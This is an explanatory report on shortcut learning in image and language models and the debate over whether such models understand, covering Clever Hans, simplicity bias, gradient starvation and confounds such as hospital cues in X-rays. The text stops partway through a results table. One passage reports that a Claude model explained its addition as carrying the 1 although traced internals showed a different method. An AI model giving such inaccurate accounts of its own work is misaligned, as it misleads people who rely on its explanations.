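# Shortcut learning, stochastic parrots and whether large machine-learning models understand

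## What would it mean for a model to understand?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to reach right answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them, and so to fail when the cue is missing or misleading. It affects both image classifiers and large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and much of the evidence in the long dispute over whether such models understand what they process comes from it. Animals also learn shortcuts, and the best-known case, the horse Clever Hans, predates computers.

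Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who exhibited him around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, and appeared to add, read, recognise musical notes and work out the weekday of a given date. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst gave the explanation in *Clever Hans* (1907, in English 1911). He compared questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. When asked to tap the number on a card, Hans was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31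 when the questioner knew the total. Large blinders had a similar effect. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

Hans, the horse, was following the questioner's posture. After posing a problem, the questioner bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could produce wrong answers at will. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

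The horse had learned to react to movements that most onlookers never noticed, which is difficult but is not arithmetic. The questioner at an ordinary exhibition knew the answer, so the cue was always there, and more such exhibitions would not have exposed it. Poorly controlled tests did not expose it either. When Hans wore smaller blinders, it was often unclear whether he could see the questioner, and he answered 72% of those unclear trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, so the horse seemed to need no visual cue.

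### Training and the held-out test

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, developers collect examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and choose a loss, which is a formula whose value rises as the model's output gets further from that answer. A training program runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. The program repeats this with the next batch, and no step refers to why an answer is right.

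A model could lower its loss by memorising the examples, so developers normally set some aside at random before training and measure accuracy on those. This held-out test is in-distribution, meaning its items come from the same source as the training data. It can detect memorisation, but it would not have exposed Hans, because new questions from the same questioners would have come with the same unintended cues.

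In a small demonstration for *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to sort the pictures by position.

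At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Call the shape rule *f* and the position rule *g*. If *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every picture *x* that the source can produce, the two rules get the same score on any test from that source, however long the test. The training pictures also contain no information that favours one rule over the other. People bring to the task the idea that shape is the "right" basis.

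The core feature is the property that makes the answer right, here the shape. A link between position and answer that holds in the training data but not in general is a spurious correlation. A shortcut is a rule that exploits such a correlation and scores well until conditions change. The next section discusses why training so often produces shortcuts. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs out-of-distribution items, which come from different conditions than the training data. These items reveal a shortcut only if they change the cue it relies on. Stars and moons of random size would make the pixel-counting rule fail but would not affect the position rule, much as the small blinders still let Hans see the questioner.

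### How developers build a language model

Modern language models go through several stages of training, and arguments about them often concern only one stage. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain the sequence plainly in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

The first and largest stage of training is next-word prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so developers can use enormous amounts of text without anyone labelling it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer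 more likely. Reasoning models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Many current models also take in images and sound. Developers often wrap the model in a program that lets it run code or search the web and passes back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a harness.

An argument that nobody could learn meaning from text alone applies to the first stage of training. It needs extra premises to cover a model that has trained on images, or on code that either ran or crashed. The remark that these systems "only predict the next word" describes the task they are trained on. But as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a training objective reveals little about how a model fulfils it, and a model might predict text by counting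 word sequences or by something far more elaborate.

### Three senses of "understand"

Much of the dispute comes from people using "understand" in different senses. In the behavioural sense, a model understands a subject if its answers stay right when surface details change, such as the wording, the names or the order of the facts. This sense is the easiest to test because it requires no access to the model's internals. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate its limits with a test from child psychology. Maxi puts chocolate in the blue cupboard, someone moves it to the green one while Maxi is away, and the child must say where Maxi will look. A model that answers "blue" may have kept track of Maxi's belief, or its training data may have contained the puzzle. Making the cupboard doors transparent helps to distinguish these explanations, because Maxi can then see the chocolate and "blue" is wrong.

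A wrong answer does not always show a lack of understanding, either. A child may fail because the question confused her, and a model that has completed only the first stage of training may fail because it does not answer in the required format, even though it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the incorrect one. Cognitive scientists call this the difference between competence and performance.

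In the mechanistic sense, a model understands if it computes with the relevant concepts to get from input to output. Blockhead, a hypothetical machine described by the philosopher Ned Block, instead looks up each reply in a gigantic table of inputs and matching replies. Its conversation could be faultless even though nothing in it would correspond to a concept. Beckmann and Queloz divide mechanistic understanding further into having concepts (one internal representation that unites many descriptions of the same thing), connecting them into facts, and finding a principle that replaces many memorised facts. Evidence for any of these has to come from inside the model, and it takes two steps. Researchers first check whether they can read Maxi's belief off the model's internal activity. Since the model might not use that information, they then change it from blue to green and see whether the answer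 changes too.

In the semantic sense, understanding depends on whether the model's words connect to anything outside language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the example of "tickle". A language model can use the word correctly in any number of sentences, but a person also associates it with a sensation. The philosopher John Searle made the general point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who answers Chinese questions by following a rule book for shuffling symbols he doesn't understand. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose argument appears later in this report, also treat meaning as a relation between language and something outside it.

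### A model that adds

Addition shows how far these senses can differ. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. It would pass any behavioural test within that range, including whether 36 + 59 gives the same result as 59 + 36, even though it does not add. Testing over a much larger range rules out such a table. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew numbers from 0 up to about 2<sup>64</sup>, which allows some 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> pairs, far too many to memorise.

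Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, got 99.8% of these sums right. When Yan and colleagues replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, using a fixed one-to-one code, its accuracy fell to 7.5%. Several small models also got thousands of sums right with the numbers in one order and wrong with them in the other. The researchers concluded that language models add by matching patterns and have not grasped the rule.

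The failure when the order changes is good evidence for that, at least for those small models. The collapse with symbols is weaker evidence, because a coded sum requires translation as well as addition, and a low score could come from failing at either. A pocket calculator carries digits by an exact procedure, yet it would score zero on this test. Training matters too. On a measure of correct carrying, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 22% with digits to 0.3% with symbols. A version of the same model trained further on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek R1, dropped from 44% to 35%. Practice at working in steps therefore supplied some of what these models, which are now old, had lacked.

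Behaviour alone could not settle whether the models had a rule, so other researchers examined their internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It found parallel paths, including one that estimates the total and another that computes its exact last digit, which together yield 95. This is neither a stored answer nor the method taught in schools. Yet when asked how it got the result, the model writes that it carried the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about that method. However, Anthropic estimates that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

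Other studies disagree about how orderly such mechanisms are. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", a small set of neurons that each activate for a particular pattern of inputs. Many of these neurons must combine to produce a right answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports something closer to a procedure in Llama 3 8B, where the form of the problem, the sums and carries, the digits of the result and the final output become detectable in turn at deeper layers of the network. These findings may be compatible, because a set of narrow rules can include rules about carrying. On either account, the models are not just reciting memorized sums, but they also don't apply one general rule to every sum.

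None of this shows whether the model understands numbers in the semantic sense. Haiku's paths handle size and final digits, which are real properties of numbers. Whether the model connects "36" to thirty-six of anything is a separate question, which nobody asks about the calculator.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Two claims recur in the literature, often in the same paragraph. The strong claim is that models of this kind cannot understand, however large they become. One opinion piece that Mitchell and Krakauer discuss held that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe". The weak claim is that models often rely on shortcuts.

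In a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense, and 49% did not. Van Duijn and colleagues still called the field "deeply divided" in October 2026.

The strong claim is that large machine-learning models cannot understand, and what counts as evidence for it depends on the sense of "understand". If understanding is defined by behaviour or internal mechanism, one well-documented model that met the standard would refute the claim, but even a long record of failures could never establish it, because the next model might succeed. If understanding is defined semantically, test scores have almost no bearing on the claim. Some critics hold that talk of understanding in a language model is a category error. If they are right, no test score is relevant,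 and the claim has to be judged by arguments about what meaning requires.

The weak claim is about how often something happens, and experiments can provide direct evidence about it. Each result applies to a particular model on a particular task. It may not hold for a model from a later year or with a different final stage of training, or even for the same model on another task, since Beckmann and Queloz find that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist within one system. Even where the weak claim is true, it does not imply the strong one. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to a student who passes a history exam by learning the chapter by rote, but the existence of such students does not show that people cannot understand history.

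Mitchell and Krakauer raise a harder problem for defenders of the weak claim. A large enough model might learn correlations so numerous and subtle that its answers hold up wherever anyone checks them, and they ask whether the correlations could still be called spurious or the solutions shortcuts. On the definition given above they could not, because a shortcut is a rule that fails when conditions change. Anyone who says a model uses a shortcut is therefore predicting a failure, and should explain which change would cause it.

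## Why does training for accuracy produce shortcuts?

The usual way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. As a formula:

*f̂* = arg min<sub>*f*</sub> (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*=1…*n*</sub> ℓ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th input (say, a photograph) and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label, the right answer. *f* is a candidate model, and *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is its output for that photograph. ℓ is the loss, and dividing the sum of the losses (Σ) by *n* gives the average. "Arg min" means "the *f* with the lowest average loss", and *f̂* is that model. Statisticians call the expected loss "risk", and it is "empirical" here because the average covers only the examples collected.

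Like the training steps described earlier, the formula does not depend on why a label is right, so using any cue that usually accompanies the right answer can lower the average. Lowering the average is also a sensible goal only if future inputs come from the same source as the training examples. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) identifies this assumption as the method's weak point.

### When the shortcut is the best predictor

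Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background agrees with the label in 95% of photographs. The model also reads the animal's shape, but imperfectly, and the shape cue agrees with the label in 90%. Suppose too that the cues are independent given the label, so that among cows (and among camels) a misleading background is equally common whether or not the shape misleads. Out of 1,000 photographs, one would then expect:

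| | Shape cue right | Shape cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Background right** | 855 | 95 |
| **Background wrong** | 45 | 5 |

The cues conflict in 140 photographs, and the background is right in 95 of those, or 68%, so the most accurate policy is to follow the background whenever the cues conflict. Log-odds give the same result. A cue that is right with probability *p* has the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the best predictor chooses the answer with the larger total weight. The background's weight is ln 19 = 2.94 and the shape's is ln 9 = 2.20, so the predictor always chooses the answer that the background indicates.

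This predictor scores 95% on a held-out test. If someone reverses the backgrounds, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it scores 5%. A model that used only shape would score 90% on both tests. Training worked correctly here, because the shortcut is the optimum under the formula, and it would remain the optimum with more photographs from the same source.

In Colored MNIST, a popular benchmark, the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads every digit correctly still scores only 75%. The digit's colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one batch of training data and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) reports that ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test. The same network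 trained on grey digits got 73.0%. This failure does not show that networks neglect better cues, because colour predicted the training labels better than digit shape did.

### When the core feature predicts better

Now suppose the shape cue is right 99% of the time. Its weight rises to ln 99 = 4.60, which exceeds the background's 2.94, so the best predictor follows the shape, the core feature, whenever the cues conflict. This predictor is 99% accurate whether or not anyone reverses the backgrounds. The background rule makes five times as many errors even on the original source, but training may still produce a model that relies on the background.

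One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias is, using artificial data in which they controlled every cue. Each example was a list of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. One number was a simple cue. A single cut-off on it separated the classes, except in 10% of examples, where it fell in a middle range that carried no information. Guesses on those examples would be right half the time, so a rule based on this cue could reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly, but a rule using one needed six cut-offs because the classes alternated across seven bands of values.

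Shah and colleagues trained small networks of six sizes on these data and searched over four training settings, including the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. When the researchers scrambled the simple cue, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Scrambling all 49 perfect cues made no difference. The networks could use the bands, because accuracy reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple cue and trained again.

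The networks had thus relied on one simple cue and ignored 49 better ones, which lowered their accuracy on an ordinary in-distribution test. This contradicts the common description, which *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* repeats, that empirical risk minimisation exploits every correlation in the data. Accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the simple cue allows, so the networks must have memorised many of the examples whose labels the cue did not determine. Memorising them lowered the training loss but did not help the networks classify new examples.

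These data are very artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". Using more natural images, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures use a few low-frequency cues (broad, gradual variations across the image), although the many high-frequency cues in the fine detail predict better.

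"Simple" also needs a meaning beyond the number of cut-offs. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They varied the two separately. When one cue had a much stronger signal than the other, networks relied on it too heavily, even though it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks had more of this bias, and linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, had little. In another test, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours served as the two cues. A standard image network tended to rely on the colour of whichever object covered more pixels, even when that colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which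 may partly explain why networks use them.

### How one cue crowds out another

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for an effect that occurs during training. With two classes, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), where *m* is the model's score in favour of the right answer. An example's effect on the weights depends on the slope of this curve, whose size is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*m*</sup>), or one minus the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. An example that the model already gets right with confidence therefore has almost no effect on further training.

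In the cow and camel case, a model that has learned nothing gives every answer a probability of 0.5, so each of the 1,000 photographs pushes with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 500. Suppose the model learns the background first and gives it a weight of 2.94. Each of the 950 photographs with typical backgrounds then pushes with a strength of only 0.05, and each of the 50 exceptions with 0.95. The total drops to 95, so the model will learn shape at roughly a fifth of the original speed. If there were no exceptions, the push would keep shrinking towards zero as the background's weight grew, and the model might never learn shape.

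Pezeshki and colleagues defined this idea formally. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger in the training data makes the fully trained network respond less to *j*, that is, if d*z<sub>j</sub>*\*/d(*s<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>) < 0, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* and *z<sub>j</sub>*\* is the trained network's response to feature *j*. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples. The proof covers only two classes and an idealised, extremely wide network, but they saw similar effects in ordinary networks.

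The researchers' simplest demonstration used two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now used only horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not change this.

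Pezeshki and colleagues also borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could predict the moves from the arrows alone. They argue that the harm comes from training stopping there, even though the book contains everything needed to learn chess, and not from learning the arrows in itself. They add that starvation can be useful when the dominant cue is reliable, because it keeps the model from learning weaker and perhaps accidental cues.

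The same arithmetic can support a more hopeful conclusion. The 50 exceptions supply 5% of the total push on the weights at the start of training, but half of it once the model has learned the background. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this shift can be enough for capable models to overcome simplicity bias and learn the core feature. Starvation should therefore be worst when the shortcut has no exceptions. When it has some, the outcome depends on whether the model learns the core feature or memorises the exceptions, as Shah's networks did.

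### Shortcuts in easy tasks

The accounts above all rely on the shortcut being easier to learn or more predictive than the core feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where neither was true. A linear rule could predict the label perfectly from the core feature, while the shortcut was right only part of the time. Linear classifiers still learned to rely on the shortcut, which the researchers traced to two imbalances in the training data.

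They call one a geometric skew. Given enough time, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights) tends towards the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. Separating many photographs by shape takes larger weights than separating a few, probably because a large collection contains more difficult cases. The classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for the many typical photographs and the shape only for the few exceptions.

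Let *w*<sub>all</sub> be the smallest shape weights that separate all the photographs, and *w*<sub>min</sub> the smallest that separate the exceptions alone. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that if the background cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2√(‖*w*<sub>min</sub>‖/‖*w*<sub>all</sub>‖), where ‖·‖ is the overall size of a set of weights. If *w*<sub>min</sub> is a twenty-fifth the size of *w*<sub>all</sub>, the background's weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the background changes the model's score by at least 1.2. Training ensures only that each photograph scores at least 1 in favour of the right answer, so the model would misclassify a photograph near that minimum if its background were reversed.

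The other imbalance, a statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. The first training steps roughly follow the average of the examples, so if the background is right 95% of the time, its weight grows almost as fast as the shape's. Later steps would undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The background's share of the decision declines only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. At that rate, halving the share it had after 1,000 steps would take a million steps in total.

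To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced set of images in which an added cue matched the label half the time. They then copied the images where it matched until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information, and a classifier that separated the original set would separate the enlarged one equally well, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue. The researchers conclude that no single mechanism explains why classifiers fail under spurious correlations, even in very simple tasks.

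### Equal scores, different models

If several rules fit the training data equally well, chance may decide which one a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out score. The paper contrasts this with structural failures, such as the first cow and camel case, where the best-scoring model has to use the shortcut.

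One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which *β* is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts show only the growth rate, *β* − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.3 a day for a disease with *β* = 0.8 and *D* = 2 and also for one with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 10, so both fit the early data perfectly. But in this model, about 8% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 40% at the peak of the second.

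D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in image classifiers by training the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, the 50 models had nearly identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated photographs.

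A language experiment found that versions of the same model can differ in the shortcuts they learn. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions had similar test scores. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each job was about 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others.

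This is good evidence that data and architecture do not fully determine which shortcut a model learns, but the choice of seed explains only a small part of the failures. Pixelation lowered the average image model's accuracy by 56 points, while the typical difference between seeds was two or three. Most of the drop was common to all 50 models, so it probably came from something they shared, such as the training data or a bias like the one Shah and colleagues found. However, D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only some of the models that the procedure could return, so the full variation may be larger.

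### The Waterbirds dataset

A tester can measure how much a model relies on a known shortcut by separately scoring the groups of examples where the shortcut fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset for this purpose called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear against water, and 95% of the landbirds appear against land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land, the smallest of the four groups.

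A network pretrained on other photographs and then trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on new ones. But its worst-group accuracy, the score on whichever of the four groups it handled worst, was 60.0%. Overall accuracy can hide this because a group that makes up 1.2% of the images can lower the average by at most 1.2 points. The bird is supposed to determine the label in this dataset, so the network is not simply following the better cue. However, some of the original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version.

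Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, which gives some idea of the order in which the network learned. Average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, close to what a rule that used only the background would get. With longer training the network learned something about birds, since it later got 60% of the hardest group right. But it had fitted all 56 of the waterbirds on land in the training set and still failed on many new ones, so it had partly learned from these exceptions and partly memorised them.

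A strong penalty on large weights, a common way to stop a model from memorising, also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 21.3%, while average accuracy remained at 95.7%. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a mathematical reason to expect something like this. They prove that, in linear regression with such a penalty, a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature around the setting with the lowest in-distribution error. A developer who adjusts the penalty to get the best ordinary test score therefore gets a model that relies more on the shortcut than it would with a slightly weaker penalty.

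The comparison between average and worst group also applies to AI agents, which choose actions rather than just label inputs. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to search the web for factual questions and run Python for mathematics. During training, the factual questions came with a specific pair of formatting tags. When the researchers added the same tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

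### Animals, students and networks

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a framework that covers all of these cases by arranging decision rules in nested sets. Some possible rules fit the training data, some of those also do well on a held-out test from the same source, and a few of those keep working when conditions change. Rules that fit the training data but fail the held-out test are overfitted, meaning that they fit accidents of the training examples. Shortcuts pass the held-out test but fail when conditions change.

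In this framework, shortcuts have two causes. The data must contain a shortcut opportunity, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass, and the learner must combine the available cues in a way that leaves out the intended one. Which cues it uses depends on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into its architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. For example, the network that sorted stars and moons by position had an architecture that treats each pixel location separately. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the image, could not have learned that rule.

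Geirhos and colleagues also argue that shortcuts are common among learners in general. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the different paints used in it. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which surprised the researchers because rats have poor colour vision. A student who memorises a chapter may outscore one who tries to understand it, and good marks give the student no reason to change. Animals also show a counterpart to gradient starvation, called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal does too.

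Such cases led psychologists to adopt Morgan's Canon, which advises against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with networks. The rule helps researchers decide which explanation to test first, but it cannot show that the simpler explanation is true. It also depends on knowing what is simple for the learner. The shape of a cow is simple for people, but it may be much harder for a network to extract than the colour of the grass.

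### When more data or a different optimiser helps

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) gives a more precise answer by treating learning as compression, where the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. That description consists of the rule itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are wrong or uncertain. A complex rule takes longer to state, so it is better only if it shortens the corrections by more than the length it adds.

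In the cow and camel example, the background rule is right 95% of the time and the shape rule 99%. By the standard formula from information theory, correcting the background rule's errors takes about 0.286 bits per photograph, and correcting the shape rule's takes about 0.081. Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe. It saves 0.205 bits per photograph, so it gives the shorter total description only once there are nearly 4,900 photographs. With fewer, the background rule gives the shorter description, even though it is less accurate. If the shape rule is right only 90% of the time, it needs more bits for corrections than the background rule does, so its description is longer however many photographs there are.

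The theory also predicts that more data can do harm, because a large dataset can make it worthwhile to learn a complex and unreliable cue. Kasetty and colleagues found that real networks switched cues in the predicted order, though their benchmark was also partly artificial.

Other recent work supports the older accounts of timing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that an idealised network learns a spurious feature faster early in training when that feature is frequent and stronger than the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic batch-by-batch method of adjusting weights, prioritises the shortcut in a task where the core feature combines two inputs that are useless individually.

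Training settings matter more than these proofs might suggest. Geirhos and colleagues associated high learning rates with simple patterns, which would seem to favour shortcuts, but *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that high rates reduce reliance on spurious cues. As a network comes to rely on such a cue, an example that contradicts it can trigger a large correction that undoes some of that reliance.

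*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even speeds. The researchers added a pixel that gave away the label to images of handwritten digits and varied its brightness. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and SGD's simplicity bias favoured it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because SGD's bias then favoured the pixel. A developer choosing between the two would need to know which cue is dominant, which is often unknown with real data.

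## Which shortcuts do image models use?

With real images, researchers usually identify a shortcut by testing a model on pictures from a different source or by finding which parts of a picture affect its answer. The classic cases date from 2018 to 2020 and involve image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Multimodal language models, which accept pictures and text, also use shortcuts.

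### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect heat or movement. Each camera photographs the same scene, so a network can learn the scenes along with the animals. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on pictures from ten camera traps in the American Southwest. It named the wrong animal in 19% of new pictures from the same ten places and 41% of pictures from nine other places in the region. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

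When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, removing most of the background, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but errors were still more than twice as common at the new sites. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ from site to site, so the experiment shows that the network depended on something specific to the familiar sites, but not which cue it was.

### The horse classifier and the tag

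Changing a single picture can identify the cue more precisely. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs from an object-recognition contest. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a source tag, a small line of text crediting the photograph. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the contest's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for years.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found them with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model's calculation to divide its "horse" score among the pixels. For one classifier, of a type that predates modern neural networks, the largest shares were in the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the "horse" score. When the researchers pasted a tag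 onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. But it used blue borders as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others, and in aeroplane pictures this filling was usually plain blue sky. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected the pixel maps by eye, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

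### How researchers found the hospital shortcut

For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia.

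They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on those from Indiana. It was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, so the network did much better on the mixture than on either part.

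That could happen because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. The rates differed partly because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward, and partly because the labelling there was more liberal. At these rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If each pneumonia X-ray is paired with each of the others, a rule that uses only the hospital therefore ranks about 73% of pairs correctly and about 2% wrongly. In the remaining 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess, so its AUC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861.

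This showed that the shortcut would work if a network could detect it. To test whether one could, the researchers trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right were especially informative. Most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital, so covering the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

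Finally, they tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
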